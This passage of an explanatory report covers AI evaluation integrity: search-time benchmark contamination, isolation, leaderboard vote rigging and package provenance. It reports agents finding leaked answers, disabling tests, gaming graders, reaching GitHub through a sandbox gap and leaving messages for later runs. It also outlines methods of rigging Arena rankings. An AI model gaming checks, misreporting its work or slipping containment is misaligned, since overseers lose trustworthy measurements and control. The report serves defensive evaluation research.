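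Developers can limit memorisation by keeping questions secret or by writing new ones after a model's training data ends. Neither measure helps once a copy of the test is online and the agent can search for it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that anyone with access to the training data can check for memorisation once, when a benchmark comes out, whereas search-time contamination, in which the agent finds the answers during the test, is specific to each run. The same model could take the same test twice and find the answers only the second time. They therefore want developers to report search-time contamination alongside each score. They don't consider telling the model not to look for answers a safeguard, because the model might not obey.

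### Scale AI's three benchmarks

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured the problem for Scale AI, a company that tests models. In May and June 2025 they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-written questions in over a hundred fields; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions and was described by its creators as "Google-proof". They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face.

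| Benchmark | Attempts per agent | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA (four attempts per question) | 1,792 | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The paper's headline figure of about 3% fits HLE best. Pooling all the attempts gives 2.1%.

The official copies of HLE and GPQA are available only to people who request access, but some of those people have uploaded public copies. In some of these, they also removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers find a benchmark in their training data and delete it. Their motives are unknown, and they may only have been tidying the files.

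On HLE, the agents did better on contaminated questions than on the others, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions could have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

They don't say whether that means 15 percentage points or 15% of the original accuracy. They plot it as an "accuracy difference", which suggests points. The effect on the overall score is the share of questions affected multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them. For HLE this gives

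$$0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

If the fall is relative, the effect is smaller. An agent that got 40% of the contaminated questions right would lose 6 points on them and about 0.2 points overall.

Half a point is less than the random error on HLE, which is about 0.9 points for a model that gets a quarter of 2,500 questions right. Han and colleagues write that 3% can be decisive on a benchmark where one leading model beat another by only 2.2%. But the 3% is a share of questions, and the score would change by that much only if the agent would otherwise have missed all of those questions. *Background*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that blocking Hugging Face reduced performance by about 15%, but it makes the effect sound larger still by not mentioning that this applied only to the contaminated questions.

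Still, the half point covers leaks from only one site. With search turned on, Sonar Deep Research's HLE score roughly tripled, and blocking Hugging Face removed little of that gain. Some of the rest came from legitimate research, and some may have come from copies on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages dated before HLE's release, scores fell visibly, which suggests that later pages were helping. But the date filter is imprecise because many pages lack dates. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such filters aren't reliable enough and recommends testing on a frozen copy of the web.

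The results also depend on the search tool. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

### Leaks that raise scores and leaks that don't

A year later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across the whole web. They ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and separated three kinds of leak: only a link to the benchmark, a page containing the question, and a page containing both the question and its answer.

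Only the last kind consistently helped. On MedMCQA, an older set of Indian medical exam questions, the agent found pages with the answers to 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 HLE questions. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where it saw no link to a benchmark (20.8%). It is probably too high, because the agent found the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, where far more answers leaked, the same comparison shows no inflation, because the agent did better on the questions without links. With search turned off, the agent scored 72.5% on MedMCQA. If it would have got that share of the leaked questions right without the leaks, the leaks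 added about 5 points, or less if honest searching would also have helped.

Finding answers online doesn't always change a model's score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam set. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. They would matter far more on a test the model found hard.

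### What CAISI found in its own logs

CAISI, part of NIST, searched the logs of its past agent tests for cheating and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works in practice, whether or not the model knew it was doing something wrong. They divide the cases into solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task.

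| Benchmark | What the models did | Category | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Read later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

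These figures are lower bounds. People confirmed every case, but the software that picked out the cases may have missed others. The figures also include only successful cheating, and attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, but none succeeded.

The averages don't show the differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks. All five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a rate of 1% for that model, and both cases of reading later code came from o3. The four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 and o3, among the newest models in the review. The logs predate today's models, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would cheat.

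Outsiders supplied the solutions in both kinds of solution contamination. Contestants and organisers posted Cybench solutions after the original competitions, and volunteers fixed the SWE-bench bugs in later releases. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench so that agents could install packages, and o3 used it to read the fixes. A package service that provides the newest version of a library may also provide the answer to a test built from an older version.

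### Kimi K3 and the package allowlist

In August 2026, a much narrower connection caused the same problem. Frontier Security, a US company that sells model testing, was running a cybersecurity benchmark on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier Security used Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. The sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed access to sites for package maintenance, including GitHub, which also hosted the benchmark. ComplexDiscovery reports that Kimi K3 copied the benchmark's repository and read the answers from it.

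The allowlist allowed access to a whole site when the agents needed only some of the packages on it. Harbor's host lists have the same weakness. No outsider tampered with anything, and Kimi K3 did not attack anyone.

Frontier and the institute disagreed about who was at fault. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) quotes Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, who acknowledged a leak in the sandbox but also took the model's behaviour as a sign that it lacked other models' internal guardrails. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect.

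The institute is right about the configuration, since Frontier ran the test. Supporting Singer's conclusion would require a comparison with other models in the same sandbox. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had already looked up answers during CAISI's tests. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) also cites research by the institute in which every model tested sometimes cheated. Kimi K3 may cheat more often than its rivals, but one incident can't establish that.

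### Help and harm from a page's owner

These cases show that people who post web pages can affect a score, and someone who wanted to change one could use the same access. None of the cases shows an outsider trying to do so.

Posting the answers raises the scores of agents that find them. Scale AI's logs show that this has happened, though probably by accident. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could do it on purpose to manipulate an evaluation, but they report no case of it.

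A page can also mislead an agent. In one of Scale AI's logs, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE and submitted the copy's answer, which was correct. An agent that trusts such a file would probably accept a false answer too, though Scale AI didn't test this. On HLE, false answers to 3.4% of the questions could lower a score by at most 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues saw an agent misled by accident when websites listed multiple-choice options in a different order from the test. This sometimes confused the agent at first, but it could correct itself after another turn or two. Outside testing, the invented hot-dog ranking had already misled chatbots.

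A website's owner can also show different visitors different pages, because the server decides what to send in reply to each request. The owner could give one company's agent the answers while showing everyone else an ordinary article. This is an inference from how websites work, and neither search study reports an example. The closest demonstration is an experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, in which agents could see text on simulated web pages that people could not.

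A site that shows different pages to different visitors would also defeat some methods of checking a run afterwards. Han and colleagues looked only at the addresses of the pages their agents retrieved, and a reviewer who opened the same address later might see a harmless page. To find out what influenced a run, the evaluator has to save each page exactly as the agent received it.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

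An outsider who posts a misleading page can affect an agent only if the agent finds it, but anyone can help set the ranking on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) by voting. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and can vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

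Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which chooses the ratings $r$ that best fit all the votes. On the scale it uses, the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_b - r_a)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one.

To rig the ranking, a voter first has to work out which models wrote the anonymous answers. Researchers have done this with software that recognises a model's writing. In the simplest scheme, the voter votes for the favoured model whenever it appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated this for the last-placed model, at number 129. Moving it up one place took 126 votes, and moving it up 50 took 1,246. When the software recognised models with 90% accuracy, those numbers rose only to 136 and 1,383.

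Those figures count only the votes cast when the software flags a model as the favoured one. With about 190 models on the site, each appears in roughly 1% of comparisons, so 126 useful votes require about 12,600 comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimates that gaining one place takes more than 10,000 comparisons for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. The model in last place was also unusually easy to move because it started with only 2,443 votes.

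Min and colleagues found a more efficient method that uses every comparison. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the favoured model's rating. If the favoured model has often beaten model B, votes that raise B's rating tend to raise the favoured model's rating too. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Larger improvements may take more votes. In the paper's main example, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places in a simulation with about 27,000 new votes.

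Rankings can be fragile even without cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked at the top, which shows that some of the leading models are very close. It doesn't show that an attacker could do the same, because outsiders can't delete votes, and the researchers chose which ones to remove after seeing them all.

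### How well the countermeasures work

Arena's operators hide the models' names until after the vote, discard votes if an answer reveals which model wrote it, and look for bots and unusual voting patterns. They also adjust for the length and style of answers, which corrects for voters' habits more than for fraud. Researchers have proposed requiring people to log in and limiting how often they can vote.

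Limits on votes should work well against the simple scheme, because more than 10,000 comparisons from one address would be easy to notice. They are less useful against the scheme that needs fewer votes, because a person who voted 10 times a day would cast 300 votes in a month and look like an enthusiastic user.

Min and colleagues warned the operators in September 2024 and ran all their experiments on old votes to avoid corrupting the real ranking, so the studies measure how the ratings respond to false votes but not whether the operators would have caught them. In November 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) still found rankings based on Arena's data vulnerable to strategic voting, strategic nomination (entering extra models to help another), and prompts chosen to favour a particular model. Its experiments used a smaller set of votes than the full leaderboard has and mostly assumed that the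 attacker could identify the models. The problem in the rating method persists, and how well Arena's defences make up for it is unknown because testing on live rankings remains future work.

Outsiders can't easily check for fraud. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the votes that Arena publishes don't identify the voters, and one person may have cast many of them. This anonymity protects voters' privacy, but it also means that a researcher can't tell 300 votes by one person from 300 votes by different people.

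Expert judges avoid this problem, because strangers can't vote. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that one set of expert judgements was much more robust than crowdsourced ones. But experts cost more, and they can't tell a developer what the public prefers.

Rigged votes could also affect training. Arena has released more than 100,000 votes for research, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* trains a model on such votes to predict which answer a person will prefer. Developers can use such a model to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. No one has reported rigged votes affecting a reward this way, but someone who voted to promote one chatbot could influence how another learns to write.

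## Isolation: offline copies, limited network access and clean resets

Isolation means limiting what a run can read, change and contact. An agent that can't reach the live web can't find leaked answers there or attack a stranger's server by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides isolation into three axes: tooling (the tools a model can use), host (escape to the machine underneath) and network (contact with outside systems). The network was the weak axis in the incidents at AISI and Irregular, where no agent had to break out of a container because the connection was already open.

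### The path each measure closes

A developer can save copies of the websites and packages that a task needs and serve those instead of the originals. The agent then never contacts the site's own server, so the site's owner can't change what the agent reads between runs or show it a special version. Nobody can add the test's answers afterwards by editing the original page either. But if the page already contained leaked answers or an injected instruction when the developer saved it, the agent will encounter them in every run. An evaluator can find the problem later because the copy preserves the exact page the agent read, but finding it beforehand requires checking what goes into the copy and where it came from.

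If a task needs live services, an allowlist can limit the run to named hosts. A filtering proxy can be stricter, because it can refuse individual requests by their full address. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandbox lets the proxy decrypt the request, since otherwise the proxy can read little more than the host's name. Such a proxy could have let Kimi K3 download packages from GitHub while blocking access to the benchmark's own repository. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains voluntary US recommendations, combines a strict allowlist with a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic. Permitted traffic is still a risk, because strangers can write on pages of an approved host and a permitted request can carry data out.

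Giving each run its own package repository closes the channel that OpenAI's agents used to exchange notes. The repository also has to be strictly read-only, because OpenAI's agents could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install a package, and any store that fetches packages on demand changes slightly with each use. It is safer to fill the repository before the run, block further fetching, and delete the repository afterwards. A malicious package that got in beforehand will still install normally, as will a release that is newer than the test and may contain the answer.

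Credentials that expire with the run limit what a thief can do later. The FBI was still warning about TeamPCP's stolen keys more than three months after the theft, and keys that lasted a few hours would have been useless by then. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse during the run, and it doesn't cover accounts the agent opens itself. The GitHub token that passed between runs at AISI seems to have belonged to such an account, so no expiry date set by the testers would have applied to it.

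A full reset destroys the machine after each run and starts the next from a saved image, which removes any files and processes that an earlier agent or intruder left. It can't remove anything posted elsewhere, and if someone has tampered with the image, each reset restores the malicious changes. In training, a reset also doesn't undo what the model has learned. OpenAI erased its agents' message board in early July, but by then the model had learned the habit of using one.

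Developers can also run the scorer on a machine the agent has never touched, as Harbor now allows. Then neither the agent nor a malicious package in its container can edit the tests or write the reward. But the scorer still has to read the agent's work and run whatever packages its own author installed. Two 2026 studies give some idea of how much a separate scorer helps.

### Locking one path at a time

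Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising images and judging whether a sentence is positive. An agent could cheat by tampering with the scoring code or by letting its training code read the held-out test data. The researchers blocked tampering by computing the score with a clean copy of the code kept outside the agent's workspace, and blocked leaks by denying the training code access to the test files.

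They first used a script that tried both kinds of cheating every time:

| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leak succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean scorer only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Test data blocked only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers 120 attempts with each of two small models, TinyLlama and Qwen, and the results were the same for both. The round numbers are expected because a fixed script either gets past a fixed defense or doesn't. The results do show that scorer tampering and answer leaks are independent paths, so a developer who locks the scorer and sees the tampering stop still doesn't know whether answers are leaking. Outsiders can also use either path, since a website can give away answers even when the scorer is clean, and a poisoned test dependency remains poisoned in an offline sandbox.

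Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents instructed only to improve the score. About half of those runs tampered with the scoring code and none read the test data, so the clean scorer alone would have been enough, though a stronger model might well look for the test data. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because it combines equal numbers of runs from two kinds of agent. It could mean that one kind always edited the scoring code and the other never did. They also counted any edit to that code as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose.

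Full protection added about 2% to the median running time when the agent made no edits. With active agents, locking the scorer added 25–31%, because they triggered more evaluations and each evaluation needed an extra trusted check.

### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, divide a test run into more parts. They follow it through set-up, the agent's work, the handover of the result, scoring, collection of the reward, and the release of logs and feedback. Their software runs inside the testing infrastructure and records an event whenever information or control crosses one of these boundaries. They then check the events against seven conditions, which they call integrity dimensions:

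| Dimension | What it requires | What the infrastructure records |
|---|---|---|
| I1: observation | Protected material, such as answers, stays hidden from the agent | What became visible, and to whom |
| I2: authority | The agent can't change anything that belongs to the scorer | What changed, and who changed it |
| I3: handoff | Only the declared deliverable reaches the scorer | What the agent handed over and what the scorer read |
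| I4: reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted scorer | Where the reward was read from |
| I5: failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed output never counts as a pass | How scoring ended and what status followed |
| I6: release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers give nothing away to later runs | What was released, and to whom |
| I7: semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the test intends | A reviewer's label and the evidence behind it |

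The reviewers for I7 are language models, and each receives only the evidence for its own question. Their labels can flag a run but can't change the recorded events.

The researchers wrote the first six conditions in TLA+, a formal language for describing systems. A program then confirmed that safe configurations never reach a bad state, that an honest run can still finish, and that unsafe configurations produce counterexamples. This check tests the logic of the rules, but it can't show that a particular container hides the files it should.

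The adversary in this work is the agent, not an outsider. Much of the work still applies to outside tampering, because a malicious package in the agent's container can do roughly what the agent can do. But Zheng and colleagues trust the scorer within its own boundary, so if a package inside the scorer were poisoned, BenchShield would probably treat the resulting false score as properly produced.

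### How well BenchShield detected cheating

The researchers labelled 456 runs from three public benchmarks and found cheating in 314 (69%). They say this confirms the scale of the problem, but the 69% isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the collection includes cheating that someone deliberately elicited. The sampling was also uneven. Two of the benchmarks contributed 31,482 runs to the pool the researchers drew on, but only 73 of the labelled runs. The other 383 came from automated checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3.

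BenchShield first scans a task's files for openings before any agent runs. Across the three benchmarks, it found 77–100% of the complete routes that agents had used to cheat, compared with 23–94% for an earlier scanner called BenchJack. Those figures pool five attempts per task; a single BenchShield attempt averaged 66–95%. BenchShield was worse at identifying the exact channel an agent had used, doing so for 43–78% of the links in those routes.

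A task with an opening can still produce an honest run, so the researchers also tested whether BenchShield could tell what had happened in a particular run:

| Kind of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reference solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, with an opening available | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Deliberate cheating | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
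| All | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

The paper's 96% accuracy figure covers only the 126 runs that received a verdict. Over all 144 runs, BenchShield gave the right verdict 84% of the time. A language model that saw only the agent's transcript and the test result was right 36% of the time, so the extra evidence from the infrastructure helps.

BenchShield certified none of the 60 cheating runs as clean, which is the most important result for anyone relying on the scores. With so few runs, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 5%. The cheating runs were replays of recorded ones, so no agent could adapt to the checks. The basic checks take under two minutes and need no language model, while the full set costs $5–10 per run.

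### What isolation would have prevented

Zheng and colleagues then worked out which of the recorded cheats each isolation measure would have prevented on its own.

| Measure | Share of exposed tasks it would have closed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the scorer | 82–95% on each of I1 to I4 |
| Scorer's files hidden until scoring | Most of the same effect on I1 |
| Agent without administrator rights | About half on I1 and I2 |
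| Read-only task files | A third on I2 |
| No outbound network access | 2% |
| Restricted system calls | 2% |
| Fresh environment for every run | None |

The separate scorer is by far the best single measure here. Most of the openings it left for tampering were in things the agent had to use, such as the public web, a mailbox that was part of the task, or the deliverable.

The low figures for limiting network access and resetting environments are a poor reason to skip either measure, because they mostly reflect which runs were collected. Nearly every case of cheating in the collection was confined to a single container and a single run. These two measures did worst in this table, but they address what happened at OpenAI, where agents used a shared service to reach the internet and left messages for later runs. They would rank much higher in a collection of incidents like that.

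All the figures are also estimates from past runs, which nobody repeated with the measures in place. An agent that finds one route closed may try another, and in 80 of the 314 cheating runs, the agent had already used more than one independent route.

### Why a sealed test can still measure the wrong thing

None of the measures had any effect on I5 or I7, because isolation doesn't fix a scorer that treats a crash as a pass or a test that accepts the wrong kind of answer.

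In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same customer. One agent worked from the records, while another found the hidden answers online and put them into the required format. Both submitted a valid file through the authorised route and got full marks. Blocking the network would have prevented that shortcut, but checking only the final file still wouldn't show how the agent produced it.

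Even if nothing leaks, an agent can still pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. Suppose the tests for the date parser in the first example cover only three dates. An agent could write code that handles only those three, and it would pass even on a perfectly isolated machine. Isolation controls access to the test and its answers, but someone still has to read the task and the scoring rule to judge whether passing demonstrates the skill. A clean verdict from BenchShield therefore means that the agent got its score within the benchmark's rules, which may not measure the skill well.

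### The argument over realism

Isolation can also make a test less like the conditions in which people will use the model. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. A model that seems harmless offline might be dangerous with a search engine and current tools. The pressure to connect tests may also grow, since The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* notes that more capable models need harder evaluations, with more opportunities for configuration mistakes.

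Offline security tests also go out of date quickly. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that a benchmark built on last year's flaws measures familiarity with last year's problems. They compare this to research on detecting network intrusions, where people used datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade even though they were obsolete within two years. An offline test can therefore underestimate an agent that lacks its usual tools, or overestimate one whose training data included the published fixes.

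The objection to live tests is that nobody can repeat them. Some models at Irregular attacked a stranger's website that lacked common protections, which its owner could have added at any time. If a later model did worse against the site, that could mean either that the model was less capable or that the site was better defended. Abdelnabi and colleagues raise live evaluation as an option but accept that it sacrifices both safety and comparability.

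The right choice depends partly on what the score is for. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has good reason to worry that the score is too low, and may accept a result that nobody can reproduce. Someone comparing two models needs to give both the same test. The case for isolation is stronger still in training, because anything a stranger writes may end up in the traces and affect what the model learns.

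Live access may also be less necessary than its defenders suggest. AISI opened the internet mainly so that agents could download tools, and a well-stocked local repository would probably have supplied most of them. But it would have lacked anything the testers hadn't thought of, and real attackers look for such things.

### Recordings and simulations

Some designs fall between a sealed test and a live one. A recorded service plays back replies that the real one gave earlier. This is repeatable, but an agent that makes an unrecorded request gets an error that the real service wouldn't have given, and so loses marks for exploring. A simulated service, such as the websites in WebArena or the shop tools in τ-Bench, can respond to new requests, but only as well as its developers anticipated them. OpenAI's plan to give agents a cached copy of the web is closer to a recording.

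Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a different compromise that combines a stable set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a live set drawn from recent flaws and competitions. The live tasks could come from the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST updates continuously. Adding live tasks would help keep the evaluation from going out of date, but those tasks would still carry the risks of a live test.

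Han's tests of search agents, in which web access roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, show how much is at stake. They compared the live web with a smaller part of it or with no web at all, so they don't measure how faithful a recording would be. They do suggest that two quite different things can make a live score higher:

$$S_{\text{live}} - S_{\text{copy}} = \Delta_{\text{research}} + \Delta_{\text{leaks}}$$

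$\Delta_{\text{research}}$ is the gain from useful work that the agent can do only on the live web, and $\Delta_{\text{leaks}}$ is the gain from answers it finds there. If an offline copy lowers the score by ten points, it may have made the test less realistic or removed ten points of cheating. An evaluator would have to read the runs to find out which.

Small benchmarks also make the gap hard to measure. With 100 tasks and a success rate near one half, the difference between two independent sets of runs has a standard error of

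$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

or seven points. A gap of less than about 14 points could therefore be chance. Using the same tasks in both settings and repeating each one several times would narrow this.

### Standards proposed since August 2026

Some guidance on testing existed before the incidents became public. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended ways to design valid evaluations. In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from an international network of government institutes. After the incidents, the emphasis moved to containment.

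AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. AISI has since made the changes it promised in August, including tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Later the same month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended ten practices, ranging from preparation to public reporting. They advise developers to use single-use infrastructure where possible, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also advise verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents after an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents had a new message board one day after testing resumed, which supports this last recommendation.

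The recommendations fit outside tampering less well. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. A footnote counts actions caused by a hostile prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so neither attack is treated as the primary cause of a control incident. Many of the technical controls would still help against outsiders. But when an agent misbehaves, its developer may not know for days whether an outsider is responsible, and therefore whether the definition applies.

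Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, covers tests of models' cyber abilities. It cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its key actions include rehearsing emergency shutdown and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The warning about prompts is well founded, because a false statement about internet access in the prompt contributed to the Irregular incidents.

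All of this is voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute hopes to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, and isn't seeking to mandate anything. Developers may have more immediate influence over the companies that test their models, because they decide who gets early access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked all outside testers who receive unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to agree to a list of good practices.

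Anthropic has also added a classifier to its own tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It looks for a model aggressively probing its environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Irregular describes a problem with ordinary monitors, which flag the very attacks a cyber test asks for. Checking for internet access avoids part of this problem because no legitimate action reaches the internet in a test that is supposed to be offline, so any connection is a reason to stop the test.

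Rules for tests that need the internet are less settled. Irregular promised an open white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access. On 4 August, OpenAI said it would contribute to the paper, review how it approves outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and, within weeks, bring together national institutes, evaluators and other laboratories for talks. As of early December, it appears that Irregular hadn't published the paper and OpenAI hadn't announced a shared standard from the talks.

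## Provenance: pinned versions, signatures and build records

Isolation doesn't help if a developer installs a malicious package before sealing the sandbox. Developers can guard against this with provenance, a checkable record of where a file came from, who published it and whether it has changed. They have good tools for recording the provenance of software packages, but much weaker ones for the web pages, tool outputs and traces that agents learn from.

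### What each check proves

If a package file's hash matches one the developer recorded earlier, the file hasn't changed since then, though it may have been harmful from the start.

To sign a file, a publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but that person may have stolen the key.

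A build record, which PyPI and others call a provenance attestation, is a signed statement of which source code and automated process produced a package. Developers can use it to confirm that the package came from the project's public repository rather than a stranger's computer. It doesn't show that the source code was safe or that nothing malicious ran during the build.

A file can pass all of these checks and still do harm. A malicious maintainer could put bad code in the public repository, build it in the normal way and sign the result. Someone would have to read or test the code to find the problem.

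### Which LiteLLM installations a pin would have protected

Developers usually pin packages with a lock file, which lists the exact version and a hash of every package a project needs, including indirect dependencies. The installer then refuses any file with a different hash. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which people often use for this purpose, doesn't produce a true lock file because it records versions without hashes.

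The LiteLLM case shows how much depends on the details:

| How a developer installed LiteLLM on 24 March | What they got while the malicious versions were live |
|---|---|
| No version specified | A malicious version |
| A range of versions that included new releases | A malicious version, if the installer looked for the newest |
| An exact older version, without a hash | A clean version |
| A lock file with hashes, made before the attack | A clean version |
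| A lock file created or updated during the attack | A malicious version, with its hash recorded as correct |
| The official container image, or the source code on GitHub | A clean version |

PyPI compared the download rate during the attack with LiteLLM's normal rate and roughly estimated that 40–50% of installations were unpinned. This suggests that many users had no protection.

Agent developers who install packages at the start of each run are especially exposed. The malicious versions were available for 152 minutes, so one unpinned installation at a random time that day had about an 11% chance of getting one. For $n$ installations at independent times, the chance of at least one infection is

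$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{152}{1440}\right)^n$$

which is about 67% for ten. A training job that started fresh containers all day would almost certainly have been infected.

Pinning an exact version without a hash was enough in March, but someone with a stolen publishing token could still have added a new file to an old release, and an installer might have chosen that file. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the registry closed most of this gap in July, after the LiteLLM attack restarted a stalled discussion. PyPI knew of no one who had exploited the gap. The change caused little disruption, because only 56 of the 15,000 packages that PyPI checked had added files for the newest version of Python more than 14 days after a release.

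LiteLLM could also have stopped the attack before it reached users by pinning the Trivy scanner by hash in its build system. The build system would then have kept running the old copy even after the attackers moved Trivy's version tags.

Pinning also matters for the tools agents use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a script for an agent named a dependency without fixing its version. A reviewer could approve the script while the dependency was harmless, and the dependency's publisher could later replace it with malicious code that no review at installation could have found. A lock file would have prevented this with almost no effort from the script's author.

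### Signing without a password to steal

PyPI no longer accepts PGP signatures, which required maintainers to manage their own keys. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes the replacement, which is easier to use and lets the registry verify each signature.

The replacement builds on trusted publishing. A maintainer tells PyPI which automated build process may release a project, and PyPI gives that process a short-lived token, so there is no permanent password for an intruder to copy. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses the same proof of identity to sign the release, so the maintainer doesn't need to keep a signing key either. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub release tool get attestations automatically.

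Adoption has grown but is far from complete. When PyPI launched attestations in late 2024, 20 of 360 leading packages had them, according to the forum announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. By the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing, and 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation. A developer who refused every package without an attestation would therefore struggle to install much. Trusted publishing has also spread to npm, crates.io and RubyGems, the main registries for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby (EuroPython, *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?*, 2026).

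LiteLLM wasn't using any of this in March, so PyPI couldn't distinguish an upload made with its stolen password from one made by the maintainers. If LiteLLM had been publishing attestations, the malicious files would probably have lacked them, since the attackers bypassed its build system. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* makes this argument about an unnamed Python project attacked in the same way. Python's new lock-file format can record which build process published each file, so a developer updating the lock file would see that record disappear. This helps only if the developer or a program checks for the record, so an automatic update that accepts files without attestations gains nothing from the format.

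LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing. It also signs its container images. According to its instructions, it uses the same key for all of them, so anyone who stole that key could sign a malicious image.

Developers can sign models in the same way, by hashing each file of weights and signing the list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends hashes and signatures for models, along with an internal registry of approved versions. These would expose a checkpoint that someone had swapped after publication. They wouldn't help against the attacker in *Kerkoporta*, who trains a backdoored model and publishes it under their own name, because the signature would be genuine.

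### Malicious packages with valid build records

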